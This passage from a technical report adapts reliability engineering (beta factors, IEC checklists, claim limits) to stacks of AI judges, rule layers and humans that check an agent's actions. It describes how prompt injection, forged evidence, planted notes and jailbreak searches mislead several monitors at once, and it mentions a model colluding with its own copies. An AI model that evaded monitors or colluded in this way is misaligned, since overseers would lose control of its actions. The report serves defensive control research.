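| From 70 up to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| At least 120 | 0.5% | 1% |

The categories add up to 100 points, and only automatic self-tests can raise a system's total above that. IEC splits each score into X, for measures that work better with frequent self-tests, and Y, for the rest. The total is X + Y for failures that the self-tests cannot detect and X(Z + 1) + Y for those they can, where Z ranges from 0 to 2 depending on how thorough and frequent the tests are. In one of IEC's examples, X is 33.5 and Y is 25.5, which gives 59 points and a β of 2%. With the best self-tests, the total for detectable failures rises to 126 and their β falls to 0.5%.

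Self-tests get this credit because they can shut the plant down after a shared hardware fault reaches the first channel but before it reaches the others. Judges check a command within seconds of each other, so Z should be zero for them.

IEC acknowledges that it knew of no data to calibrate the method and that its tables rest on engineering judgement. Rausand and Lundteigen add that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary and that even designers find many of the questions hard to answer. They also note that one or two improvements usually leave β unchanged. For example, replacing one electronic channel with relays would raise a system's score from 46 to 53, but β would stay at 2%.

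### What field failures showed

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, compared such values with experience. Their team, led by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, went through about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and looked for dangerous failures that automatic tests had not caught. The new values of β were about two to four times those in the industry's 2013 handbook:

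| Equipment | Dangerous failures | Of which in common-cause events | β in the 2013 handbook | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

All the new values exceed 10%, the highest value the IEC checklist can give for sensors and actuators. The more recent *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) lists updated β values and a much larger set of operating data among its main revisions.

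The field values are less precise than they look. For shutdown valves, 68 of 279 failures were common-cause, which gives a β of 24%, but those 68 came from only 12 events. Counting each event as a failure of two valves lowers the estimate to 10%. A third formula, which allows for the size of the group, gives 16%, and the team settled on 12%. The team's counts also include valves that failed together but belonged to different safety functions, which pushes the estimates up. β for these valves ranged from 5% to 40% across installations.

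Hauge and colleagues did not estimate β for logic units, the equipment closest to software, because the installations did not label them separately. Their results therefore can't provide a β for a judge, but they do show which way experts' values erred when nobody had checked them against failures. The results also suggest that the values erred because plant staff had often failed to recognize multiple failures as common-cause, even when the same fault appeared in test after test. A software company could make the same mistake by logging a bad deletion as one incident without recording that two judges had approved it.

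### Which questions still apply to language models

IEC limits the method to hardware. It considered software failures impractical to model and warned users not to assume that the result covers them. The current edition, IEC (2010), keeps this scope and describes the annex as a method for "hardware-related common cause failures". When a judge misreads a command, no hardware has failed, so the conversion from points to β has no basis for judges.

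The scoring method can also badly underestimate β. Suppose a company runs two copies of one judge and earns every point outside the diversity category. The total is 80, which gives a β of 1%, but the true β for two copies that read the same text is close to 100%.

Some of the questions are still useful as prompts for improving a stack:

| Subject of the IEC question | Equivalent question for a safeguard stack |
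|---|---|
| Different technologies | Does one layer use fixed rules instead of a model? |
| Designers who did not communicate | Did different people write the rules and each judge's prompt? |
| Staggered maintenance | Does the company update its models, prompts and rules at different times? |
| Analysis of every field failure | After a miss, does someone check which other layers missed the same action? |
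| Operation within the tested range | Do the agent's real commands resemble the test cases? |
| Few inputs and outputs | Is the rule layer simple enough for someone to check completely? |

Separate cabinets and cables matter only for outages. When Shorthill and colleagues adapted a similar checklist to software, they replaced physical separation with input similarity, because moving a program to another room does not change its inputs. For judges, the equivalent question is whether they get their facts from different sources. Environmental testing, worth 20 points, has no close equivalent. The nearest might be a test that gives the judges false catalogue entries and misleading names.

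### A declared scale for AI reviewers

Instead of adding up points, Ghanem and Al-Bander assign one β to each degree of sharing between an AI system and its reviewer. The last two columns show what each value implies if both miss 10% of cases:

| Reviewer | β | Basis | Share of the system's misses caught | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.90 | Assumption | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Different version, with shared tools or hosting | 0.70 | Assumption | 29.0% | 7.1% |
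| Different developer and tools | 0.46 | Inferred from a panel of nine judges | 50.9% | 4.9% |
| Several developers' models plus a deterministic verifier | 0.05 | Assumption, from the top of an IEC 61508 range | 85.9% | 1.4% |

A deterministic verifier is a program that checks a result by fixed rules, like a rule layer. Only the 0.46 is connected to measured errors of language models, and those judges were classifying sentences, not reviewing an agent. The 0.46 is close to the 0.32 to 0.45 found earlier for models from different developers at a 10% error rate. The 0.90 is well above the 0.56 for one model with two prompts, although two judges that share a prompt and evidence could come much closer to 0.90.

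The 0.05 has the weakest basis because it comes from a method that excludes software. It also applies to a whole combination of checks, but a verifier only settles the errors it was written to detect. For other errors, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the models' misses are almost unrelated. Without that assumption, they calculate that β returns to 0.46 for those errors and the share caught falls from 85.9% to 50.9%. A company with a rule against the usual delete statement should not apply a β of 0.05 to deletions through the cloud provider, which the rule doesn't cover.

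Ghanem and Al-Bander test how much the values matter using the example of an internal audit team whose second agent is from the same model family as the first. The second agent catches 9.9% of the first agent's errors and the team reports 60% of those, so 5.9% are both caught and reported. When β varies from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the share caught and reported ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. Raising β alone over that range lowers the share caught from about 20% to 5%, but raises the joint miss rate only from 8.0% to 9.5%.

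Ghanem and Al-Bander also moved the four values closer together. When they removed a quarter of the spread, so that the scale ran from about 0.17 to 0.81, the ranking of their eight example audits stayed the same at miss rates up to 10% but changed at 20% and 30%. When they removed half, the ranking changed at every miss rate they tried. The scale is therefore better for choosing between two designs than for predicting how many errors either will miss, and they advise against quoting its results as expected detection rates.

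### Software in nuclear control systems

Shorthill and colleagues also had no failure data for the reactor shutdown software described earlier. They started from R. A. Humphreys's 1987 checklist, in which an analyst grades eight defences from A (poor) to E (ideal), converts the grades to points and divides the total by a constant. This gives a β between 0.1% and 30%. For software, Shorthill and colleagues raised the upper limit to 99.9% and gave nearly half the weight to two items, program diversity and input similarity.

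The group of eight processors scores 42,918 points out of 100,000, which gives the 43% share reported earlier. The pair in one division scores higher because both processors read the same sensors, so its β is 0.57. The corresponding values for hardware are 0.045 and 0.12. These values support using a much larger β for software than for pumps or valves, but they all come from grades and weights the analysts chose.

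Adding up points can also give identical components an implausibly low β. The shutdown system has another set of processors, all with the same software and inputs, and their β is also 0.57. That implies 43% of their software failures would affect only one processor, although nothing distinguishes it from the others. An installation error might explain a few such failures, but surely not 43%. Two copies of a judge could get a β as low as 0.48 by this method if the company graded itself ideal on everything except diversity and inputs.

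Multiplying the grades instead has the opposite weakness. Shorthill and colleagues describe an older method that multiplies 19 scores between 0 and 1. If 18 defences are nearly worthless, with scores of 0.99, and one is good, with a score of 0.1, β is only 0.083.

Nuclear regulators have a method that doesn't require β. Under BTP 7-19, the NRC's guidance on digital control systems, a designer assumes that a software defect has disabled every copy of a protection program, then shows that other equipment or the operators would keep the consequences of each accident within set limits. If they would not, the plant needs another means of protection that is unlikely to share the defect. The reactor in the study has backups of this kind, including a separate protection system and manual controls in two rooms.

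The company with the database could do the same by assuming that every layer approves the deletion and asking whether it could recover. It could recover if it kept backups under an account the agent cannot reach. PocketOS would have failed this test, because one call deleted both its database and its backups. The approach works well for damage the company can undo, but it helps little if an agent sends customers' records to a stranger.

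### No credit and claim limits

The most cautious choice for a common-cause group is to assume that redundancy adds no protection. β is then 1 for the best layer in the group, and the joint miss rate equals that layer's miss rate. If one judge misses 20% of dangerous actions and another misses 5%, the pair's assumed miss rate is 5%. The true rate can't be higher, provided that the 5% holds for the commands the agent actually proposes.

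A company that always uses a β of 1 ignores protection it really has. In Yang's test, Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions but jointly missed only 5.2%. The company would also calculate no benefit from paying for a more independent judge.

A claim limit, which is less severe, caps the reliability that anyone may attribute to a redundant system, whatever the calculation shows. IEC in effect sets a limit on β by noting that values below 0.5% for logic systems or 1% for sensors "would be difficult to justify". Britain's nuclear regulator instead limits the failure probability claimed for the system. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* advise against claiming that common-cause failure will defeat a system less than once in 100,000 demands, and call for weaker claims if the system is complex or novel.

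Suppose a company never claims a joint miss rate below 2%, however many judges it uses. Five judges that each miss 10%, with a β of 0.05, have a calculated joint miss rate of 0.5%, which the limit raises to 2%. Adding more judges can't lower the claimed rate any further. The limit doesn't affect two judges that also miss 10% each but have a β of 0.46, because their calculated joint miss rate is 4.9%.

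Nobody has established the right limit for language models. All 67 models in the mathematics test failed on the same 5.2% of problems, which suggests that the limit may have to be a few per cent for difficult cases, not one in 100,000.

### A simple layer that may be perfect

Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to combine two channels without estimating β. Channel A is complex and fails on a known share of demands, p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail. The assessor estimates p_B, the probability that B is imperfect, rather than how often B fails.

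If B is perfect, the two channels can never fail together. They can do so only if B is imperfect and A fails. Whether B has a flaw is a fixed fact about B, so it doesn't change from one demand to the next and doesn't alter the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen one. The probability that both fail is therefore at most

J ≤ p_A × p_B

The earlier warning against multiplying miss rates doesn't apply here, because p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, not B's miss rate. The limit is based on the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so it holds even if B's flaw affects exactly the demands on which A fails.

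An ordinary rule layer does not qualify as B. The one in Yang's test missed 75 of 560 dangerous actions, so it is certainly imperfect, p_B is 1, and the limit is the judge's own miss rate. Even a single known miss makes p_B 1, unless the company corrects the rule and has good reason to believe no other gaps remain.

A much cruder rule has a better chance. The company could set its cloud account's permissions so that the agent cannot delete any database, regardless of the database's name or how the agent has classified it. This rule doesn't have to recognize danger, and the provider enforces it on the call itself, so a connector that cuts off long scripts can't bypass it. An engineer can check the provider's list of operations to confirm that the agent has no permission for any that delete a database. If the engineer estimates a 5% chance of an oversight and the judge misses 10% of dangerous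 actions, the limit is 0.5%.

That 0.5% is an average over what the engineer doesn't know. There is a 95% chance that no deletions will get through and a 5% chance that up to 10% of them will. The rule also blocks every harmless deletion, including deletions of test copies that the agent may have to remove to lower the bill.

The estimates of p_A and p_B may also be wrong for the same reason. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a verifier can share a specification error with the system it checks. If the engineer forgot that restoring an old backup also destroys current data, the test set for the judge may leave it out too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with one more number, C, the probability that the reasoning about both channels fails completely:

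J ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

With a C of 1%, the limit rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. This calculation has the same form as the common-shock formula, so the method still requires a judgement about shared causes, but only for one narrow rule instead of a language model's entire behaviour.

### Whether any number is defensible

*Common Cause Failure*, a wiki page on AI agents for nuclear plants, argues that the beta factor and related methods have no equivalent for language models. These methods need records of past failures in similar equipment, and no such records exist for a model's reasoning errors. The page recommends treating a group of agents as a single adviser, with no credit for redundancy, and relying on a human as the independent barrier. Ghanem and Al-Bander agree that β for AI reviewers "remains unmeasured", but still use a scale.

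The objection is right about the checklists, but a company can't avoid β by leaving it out. If it multiplies its judges' miss rates, it has set β to zero. If it gives the second judge no credit, it has set β to 1. For two judges that each miss 10% of dangerous actions, the options in this section give these joint miss rates:

| Choice | β | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave β out and multiply | 0 | 1.0% |
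| IEC checklist for logic systems | 0.005–0.05 | 1.0–1.4% |
| Hauge and colleagues' field values | 0.11–0.20 | 1.9–2.7% |
| Shorthill and colleagues' software values | 0.43–0.57 | 4.6–5.9% |
| Ghanem and Al-Bander, different developers | 0.46 | 4.9% |
| Ghanem and Al-Bander, same model | 0.90 | 9.0% |
| No credit | 1 | 10% |

A β of zero is the hardest of these values to defend for a pair of judges, because the judges in every panel described earlier shared more errors than independent judges would. Relying on a human doesn't remove the problem, because multiplying the judges' miss rate by the employee's also assumes a β of zero.

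The company can also check a declared value by testing the judges on dangerous actions. In a test of 1,000 actions, these two judges would be expected to have about 14 joint misses if β is 0.05 and about 49 if it is 0.46. Even 300 actions should be enough to tell the two values apart, since the expected counts are about four and 15.

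## When an attacker chooses the cases

An attacker who wants the company's database deleted could plant instructions in a page the agent reads, or falsify the records the judges consult. A β measured on ordinary cases doesn't limit how often such attacks succeed, because β is an average over the test cases and the attacker searches for cases that every layer misses. Yang's β of 0.46 for Haiku and Opus, for example, came from actions that nobody had adapted to evade those models.

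### Why a low β does not keep an attacker out

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of dangerous commands independently, so β is zero and the joint miss rate J is 1%. In a test of 1,000 dangerous commands, both judges miss about ten. If each judge always gives the same verdict on the same command, an attacker who finds one of those ten can send it repeatedly and get through every time. The joint miss rate for that attacker is then 100%, even though the company measured β correctly.

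J still affects how long the search takes. If the attacker tries different commands at random, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − J)ⁿ

The attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of getting past the independent judges, and 17 for judges with a β of 0.36, whose J is 4%. Independence makes the search about four times as long but doesn't prevent it from succeeding. An attacker who learns from each refusal would need fewer attempts, so the company should investigate after a handful of blocked commands instead of letting the agent keep trying.

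Choosing the cases helps an attacker more against some pairs of layers than others. In the earlier example, two judges with the same weakness for misleading names jointly missed 1.64% of commands. An attacker who uses only misleading names raises that to 3.24%. The pair with opposite weaknesses, a rule layer and a judge, jointly missed 0.36% of each kind of command, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one kind over the other. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommend this arrangement for layered defences, with each layer strongest where attacks are most likely to get past the others.

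Littlewood and Strigini also defend using probability to reason about deliberate attacks, because the attacker doesn't know everything about the system and its owner doesn't know what the attacker will try. But they separate the time until the first successful intrusion from what happens afterwards, when intruders may exploit the same hole intensively until someone fixes it. A joint miss rate might help to estimate the time until the first intrusion, but not how much exploitation follows.

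### Three quantities that an attack test can measure

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards meant to stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. One was a guard model, a language model that classifies messages as safe or harmful. The others included filters on the wording of a prompt and probes that read the chatbot's internal activity. They ran the main tests on Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is fairly easy to mislead, and repeated them on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search tried to get a harmful answer past the safeguards.

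Such a test can measure three different things, which have different uses:

| Quantity | How to measure it | What a company can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an attacker can get the same harmful request past each layer | Attack each layer separately | Finding which harmful aims are within an attacker's reach |
| Whether two layers miss the same input | Show both layers the same attack inputs | Calculating J and β for inputs from that attack |
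| How often the whole stack fails | Attack the assembled stack | Estimating the stack's miss rate under that attack |

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, the correlation φ between the requests that got past two safeguards was 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs that excluded the guard model. These values don't by themselves show that the safeguards share a weakness, because repeating the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard gave an average φ of 0.620 between two runs. No pair of safeguards exceeded this average by more than 0.026, which is well within the scatter between repeated runs.

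The correlation exists even without safeguards because the chatbot gives in to some requests more easily than others. Accounting for this reduced the average φ of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards may still share weaknesses, but this correlation can't show whether they do, and it should never go into the formula for β. The attack succeeded 74% of the time on the unprotected model. At that rate, a φ of 0.620 would give a β of 0.86, even though that model has no safeguard layers.

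β requires layers that see the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, taken from the end of each search. Two safeguards had a φ of exactly 1, but only because neither of them blocked a single prompt. Four of the seven left nearly all the prompts untouched. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800, but almost all of those would have failed without it. A company should therefore also run the attack inputs with the layers switched off, to see which ones would have done damage.

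Even a correct J for each pair does not give the miss rate of the assembled stack under attack. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the estimates were:

| Method | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six safeguards' separate miss rates | 14% |
| Count the requests that got past all six in separate attacks | 47% |
| Attack the assembled stack | 57% |
| Attack the best of the six alone | 65% |

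The five extra safeguards lowered the rate by only 7.4 percentage points, from 64.7% to 57.3%. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama-2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% predicted from separate tests. One reason is that some safeguards change the prompt or the answer, which alters what the others judge. The same interaction affected harmless requests. The seven-layer stack around Vicuna refused 83% of them, compared with a predicted 60%.

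The kind of attack affected the results as much as the stack did. The guard model was by far the best safeguard against the main attack, letting through 3% of attempts. It let through 19% under a different kind of automated attack, even though that attack tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates. The other six safeguards let through far fewer attempts under the second attack than the first. A company that had tested only one attack could have misjudged the failure rate of its most important layer by a factor of six.

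Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the comparison with reliability engineering fails when an attacker chooses the cases, because engineers assume that the demands on a system come from a fixed distribution. They advise reporting the attack along with any measure of diversity, and treating results from a weak attacker as an upper bound on how different the layers are. A β measured with a weak attack is therefore a lower bound.

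These percentages should not be applied to the database, because both chatbots date from 2023 and the tests involved harmful text rather than agents' actions. The method also works badly for strong safeguards, which miss too few attacks for us to measure a correlation.

### Evidence that several layers read

An attacker can mislead all the judges at once if they rely on the same record. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example close to the company's. An agent proposes to delete a copy of a database that is still answering queries, but a monitoring service falsely reports that the copy is idle. Three reviewers who read only that report all have the same reason to approve, whichever models they run on. The network logs and the database's status page would have shown the activity.

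He and Yu measure this weakness by the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If all the reviewers rely on one shared report, the number is 1. If each reviewer reads a different source and approval takes two votes, it is 2. They prove that adding reviewers can't raise this minimum if approval still takes the same number of votes, because any group that could approve the action before still can.

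The number is 2 for the company's stack, which needs all four layers to pass a command. The two faults are a connector fault and a misreading by the agent's base model. Some faults already exist, which may reduce the attacker's work. If the rules and the judges' prompt both overlook deletions through the cloud provider, the attacker may only need to falsify the catalogue entry to mislead the judges and the employee.

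In simulations by He and Yu, three reviewers relying on the same false source approved 97.3% of unsafe actions when they used the same model and 96.8% when they used different ones. Three copies of one model with separate sources approved 6.7%. However, these figures follow from probabilities He and Yu set in the simulation. They have published 120 tasks for testing real models, including the deletion, but no results from those tests.

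In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) describe another design, in which a panel of models reads the same body of evidence. The design limits how correlated the models' past errors may be and, where data are lacking, treats models from one family as up to fully correlated. He and Yu list tampering with the evidence as a threat, but a correlation estimated from past cases doesn't change when someone tampers with the next one, so it would not reveal the problem.

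### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested real models as monitors, giving them separate evidence. An agent proposed payments to suppliers, and twelve monitors checked them. The monitors were four small open-weight models, each used three times: with the invoice email, with the company's vendor record and with the supplier's web portal. All twelve also read a note in which the agent justified the payment. The attacker tried to get fraudulent payments approved and correct ones refused. Zanolini ran a pilot, wrote down predictions based on it, then tested them on new payments and new attacks.

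In the second study, the monitors that any one attack reliably misled into approving a fraud all read the same source. Of 3,120 attempted frauds, 99.9% misled either no monitors or only monitors that shared a source. Part of this follows from the design, because a forged invoice can only reach the monitors that read invoices. The more informative result is that misleading text in the agent's note, which every monitor read, did not reliably make any of them approve a fraud. Zanolini acknowledges that instructing the monitors to compare the payment field by field probably helped.

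Wrong refusals occurred across sources, and how often they occurred depended on the model. Planted notes misled eight to ten of the twelve monitors at a time. All 38 notes aimed at particular models made the Ministral monitors refuse at least half of the correct payments. Seventeen of them had that effect on the Qwen monitors, nine on Llama and none on Gemma. In another test, which used older attacks, notes in the justification made the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 refuse 45% of correct payments. Planted text never misled Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra in that test, and it misled Gemini 4 Argon once.

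These patterns make it hard to choose how many approvals to require. A forged source can mislead all four of its readers, so a safe rule has to require at least five approvals. But a planted note can leave only two to four monitors willing to approve a correct payment. Zanolini instead approved a payment if the monitors in favour had read at least two different sources. Across attacked and unattacked cases, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule, which weighted some monitors more heavily, blocked 7.4%. Both rules approved about 0.1% of frauds. A simple majority vote blocked 57% of correct payments.

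Hiding the agent's note from the monitors also worked. They then refused correct payments about as often as they did without an attack. The company could likewise hide from its judges the agent's explanation of why a database is safe to delete.

### Listing the sets that can fail together

The two-source rule comes from an alternative to β that researchers in distributed computing developed for networks in which some computers fail or send false information. This alternative lists the sets of layers that one attack could defeat together, without assigning them probabilities. Its basic requirement is that no set on the list is enough to approve an action.

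Since attacks can cause wrong approvals and wrong refusals, Zanolini keeps two lists. Let A be any set of monitors that an attack could make approve a bad action, and R any set that an attack could make refuse a good one. An approval rule must satisfy two conditions:

- No set A is enough for approval.
- When any set R refuses, the remaining monitors are enough for approval.

Let A be any set of monitors that an attacker could mislead into approving a bad action, and R any set that could be misled into refusing a good one. A rule can block every bad action and allow every good one only if no A and R together include every monitor. If some A and R do, every monitor outside R belongs to A. When only the monitors outside R approve, the action could be good with R misled or bad with A misled, and no rule could distinguish the two cases.

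Zanolini illustrates this with three monitors that each read a different source, and an attacker who can forge one source or plant one note. A rule engine is a program that compares fields and ignores any text meant to persuade it, much like a rule layer. The table shows what happens if a payment needs two approvals:

| Attack | One model, two rule engines | Two models, one rule engine |
|---|---|---|
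| Forged source, fraudulent payment | One approval, so the payment is refused | One approval, so the payment is refused |
| Forged source, correct payment | Two approvals, so it goes through | Two approvals, so it goes through |
| Planted note, correct payment | Two approvals, so it goes through | One approval, so it is refused |

With two models, letting the rule engine approve payments alone would fix the last row. But a forged source could then make the engine approve a fraudulent payment, so no approval rule handles all three attacks.

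The twelve monitors in the main study had the same flaw. Zanolini had predicted that no A and R would cover all of them, but the prediction failed. One planted note misled ten monitors, and the other two both read the invoice, so a forged invoice could have made them approve a fraud. Zanolini reports a negative worst-case result for this panel: no rule based on the twelve verdicts could withstand every attack in the study.

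Adding a rule engine that read the vendor record fixed the panel. Under the same attack, the engine and the two invoice readers still approved the correct payment, and together they had read two sources. With the engine added, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count. However, a forged vendor record would mislead the engine too. If an attacker could forge one record and also mislead every language model, at most one dependable monitor would remain, unless the panel had three rule engines reading three separate records.

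For the database, the company could give one judge the catalogue entry and the other the provider's traffic records, and have a rule check when anyone last wrote to the database. An attacker who falsified the catalogue would then directly mislead only one of the three layers, and either of the others could still block the deletion. The drawback is that, because any one layer can block an action, an attacker could also halt harmless work by misleading just one. In Zanolini's pilot, a rule that required every monitor to approve blocked 98.5% of correct payments. The company may accept some false blocks to protect live data, but probably not on routine commands.

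If a model deliberately let through the actions of another copy of itself, the set of all layers that run on that model would also belong on the list.

### How many sources are really separate

The rule fails if two apparently separate sources get their facts from the same place. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, count the sources for a fact as the smallest number of organisations or systems an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for it. If the traffic records and the time of the last write come from one monitoring feed, they count as one source.

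Separate sources are scarce. Pandey and colleagues found that about three-quarters of 70,966 people, companies and other entities under international sanctions appeared on only one authority's list, and about 15% appeared on three or more. They also checked 450 software packages for evidence of which code repository each came from. Three kinds of evidence seemed to be available for 16% of the packages, but two of the three depended on GitHub, so no package had more than two separate sources.

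Two sources are enough to notice a forgery but not to tell which source is false. If an attacker can corrupt k of N separate sources, at least N − k still report the true value and at most k report a false one. The true value is sure to have more support only if N is greater than 2k, so it takes three sources to withstand one forgery. Pandey and colleagues tested this on payments with five sources, one of which contained an attack. Four of the five language models followed the attacker's instructions, and an agent that trusted those models made between 72% and 100% of the fraudulent payments. A rule that compared the sources allowed none.

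The tests used one model to read all five documents, each in a separate session. Pandey and colleagues warn that a systematic fault in such a reader could affect every source, even when the documents are kept apart. The company's connector could undermine separate evidence in the same way.

A list can also miss combinations that no attack has yet produced. When Zanolini replayed 18 planted notes from the pilot on new payments, one misled all nine monitors that ran on Qwen, Gemma and Ministral, a combination missing from the second study's list. The three Llama monitors still covered all three sources, so the two-source rule would have held. But the company would have to add that combination to its list and check its own rule again, as it would after any new attack.

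## Calculating and reporting the corrected miss rate of a whole stack

Suppose the company with the database declares four miss rates: 10% for the same-model judge, 10% for the other developer's judge, 13% for the rule layer and 20% for the employee. All four should apply to dangerous commands that the agent itself proposes. The first three are close to what Yang measured for Haiku, Opus and the rule layer. The employee's 20% is generous, since Anthropic's paid testers missed 86%.

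### From four miss rates to one

Engineers in the process industry often multiply such rates in a method called layer of protection analysis. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that the method requires layers to be independent of each other and of whatever starts the accident, and recommends a fault tree where dependence is too important to ignore. The company's stack meets neither condition, because the judges share misses and one of them runs on the model that made the mistake. Calculations for AI agents often assume independence too. For example, *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) treats the terms of its risk formula as independent and leaves correlation to future work.

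The company can see what the assumption is worth by relaxing it one step at a time:

1. If all four layers are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.13 × 0.20 = 0.00026.
2. With a β of 0.46 between the judges, the value found earlier for Haiku and Opus, c is 0.046 and q is 0.054/0.954, or 0.0566. The judges jointly miss 0.046 + 0.954 × 0.0566² = 0.0491. Multiplying by 0.13 and 0.20 gives 0.0013.
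3. If the summary repeats the judges' error, the employee approves everything that both judges miss. The factor of 0.20 disappears, which leaves 0.0491 × 0.13 = 0.0064.
4. If the same-model judge also misses everything that the other judge misses, only the other judge and the rule layer protect the database, and the result is 0.10 × 0.13 = 0.013.

The last column below assumes that the agent proposes 20 dangerous actions a year.

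| Assumption | Joint miss rate | Compared with independence | Average time between lost databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four layers are independent | 0.026% | 1 | 190 years |
| The judges have a β of 0.46 | 0.13% | 5 times | 39 years |
| The employee also adds nothing | 0.64% | 25 times | 8 years |
| The same-model judge also adds nothing | 1.3% | 50 times | 4 years |

The third row is the best starting point for this company, because its employee reads only the summary. The row's estimate may be slightly pessimistic, since an employee will occasionally refuse a command for unrelated reasons. Its size is still plausible, because in Yang's test the rule layer and the three Claude judges, with no human involved, jointly missed four of 560 dangerous actions, or 0.7%. The Wilson interval is 0.3% to 1.8%, and the independence estimate falls far outside it.

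Even the figure in the fourth row depends on the rule layer being no more likely to miss a command the judges missed than to miss other commands. If the company knows nothing about dependence, the only upper limit on the stack's miss rate is the lowest miss rate of any single layer. Here that is 10%, almost eight times the figure in the fourth row.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the 0.13% in the second row and changes one input at a time. The range for the rule layer covers Yang's three collections of test actions, and the range for the judges covers two versions of Claude Sonnet in the same study. The range for β is the resampling interval given earlier for Haiku and Opus.

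| Input | Range | Joint miss rate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer's miss rate | 6% to 53% | 0.06% to 0.52% | 8.8 |
| Employee's miss rate on commands that both judges miss | 20% to 100% | 0.13% to 0.64% | 5.0 |
| Miss rate of both judges | 4% to 17% | 0.05% to 0.23% | 4.6 |
| β between the judges | 0.34 to 0.58 | 0.10% to 0.16% | 1.6 |

The exact value of β matters least. Raising β from zero to 0.34 nearly quadruples the joint miss rate, but raising it from 0.34 to 0.58 increases the rate by only about half. A company that has accepted a realistic β for its judges would therefore learn more from testing its rule layer and its employees than from refining β.

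This holds only if the range for β comes from language models. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests testing nuclear risk estimates with common-cause probabilities between zero and 0.2 times the probability that a single component fails. For the company's judges, that range would give joint miss rates of 0.026% to 0.069%. Even the higher rate is only about half the one in the second row of the first table.

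The IAEA also has a sensible way to choose which common-cause groups to study in detail. The analyst gives every group a rough, cautious β, calculates the overall risk, and picks only the groups that contribute most. The IAEA uses a rough β of 0.1 for hardware. A company could use a β of 1 for its judges, which gives a miss rate of 0.26% in this example if the employee is independent and 1.3% if the employee adds nothing.

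The rule layer's miss rate varies widely between kinds of command. In the collection where the rules missed 53%, Opus seems to have missed almost nothing, so combining the rules' worst rate with the judges' average rate could overstate the risk. It is better to calculate a joint miss rate for each kind of command, using each layer's rate for that kind, and then average the results, weighted by how often the agent proposes each kind.

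Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, show why with a calculation for a chatbot that looks up documents. They assume that the model refuses 60% of attacks typed by a user, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. If the layers fail independently, 6% of these attacks succeed (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). But the input filter doesn't check retrieved documents, so adding it to the model only reduces the success rate of attacks hidden in them from 80% to 76%. Requests for documents that the user has no right to see pass all three layers, and only access controls on the documents stop them. A single average would hide that some attacks face only one effective layer.

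These percentages are assumptions, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying them does not work when layers share a weakness. For instance, input and output filters trained on English may both fail on Telugu written in Latin script.

### Comparing three purchases

Suppose the company has money for one improvement: a third judge, a better rule layer, or a new approval screen that shows the employee the raw command. Each could help a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether it catches the commands that now get through. The baseline for comparing them is the current stack's corrected miss rate of 0.64%.

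| Change | Joint miss rate if it helps little | Joint miss rate if it helps a lot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64% | 0.64% |
| A third judge with a 10% miss rate | 0.60% | 0.42% |
| A rule layer with half as many misses | 0.64% | 0.32% |
| The raw command for the employee | 0.60% | 0.13% |

The higher figure for the third judge comes from the common-shock model, in which three judges jointly miss 4.62% instead of 4.91%. The lower figure uses the 3.20% that Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate with beta-distributed difficulty. An extra judge would also block more harmless commands. In Yang's test, Opus and Haiku each blocked or flagged 4% to 5% of harmless actions.

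Halving the rule layer's misses halves the joint miss rate only if the new rules work as well on the commands the judges miss as on other commands. Yang's extra cloud rules worked less well on the commands the judges missed, so the company should write rules for the commands that the judges jointly miss and test those rules on fresh commands of the same kind.

For the employee, the lower figure assumes a 20% miss rate on the commands that both judges miss. The higher figure uses 95%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers missed commands that had got past the classifier. The new screen could have the largest benefit of the three, but the company would have to test it on its own staff before relying on that benefit.

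If the company had no rule layer, adding one would probably be the best purchase. In Yang's test, the four possible panels of three judges had 98 joint misses in total, with some actions counted more than once and deferrals counted as misses. The rule layer caught 86 of these, while the judge left out of each panel caught 22. Rules look less useful in the company's table because the company already has a rule layer.

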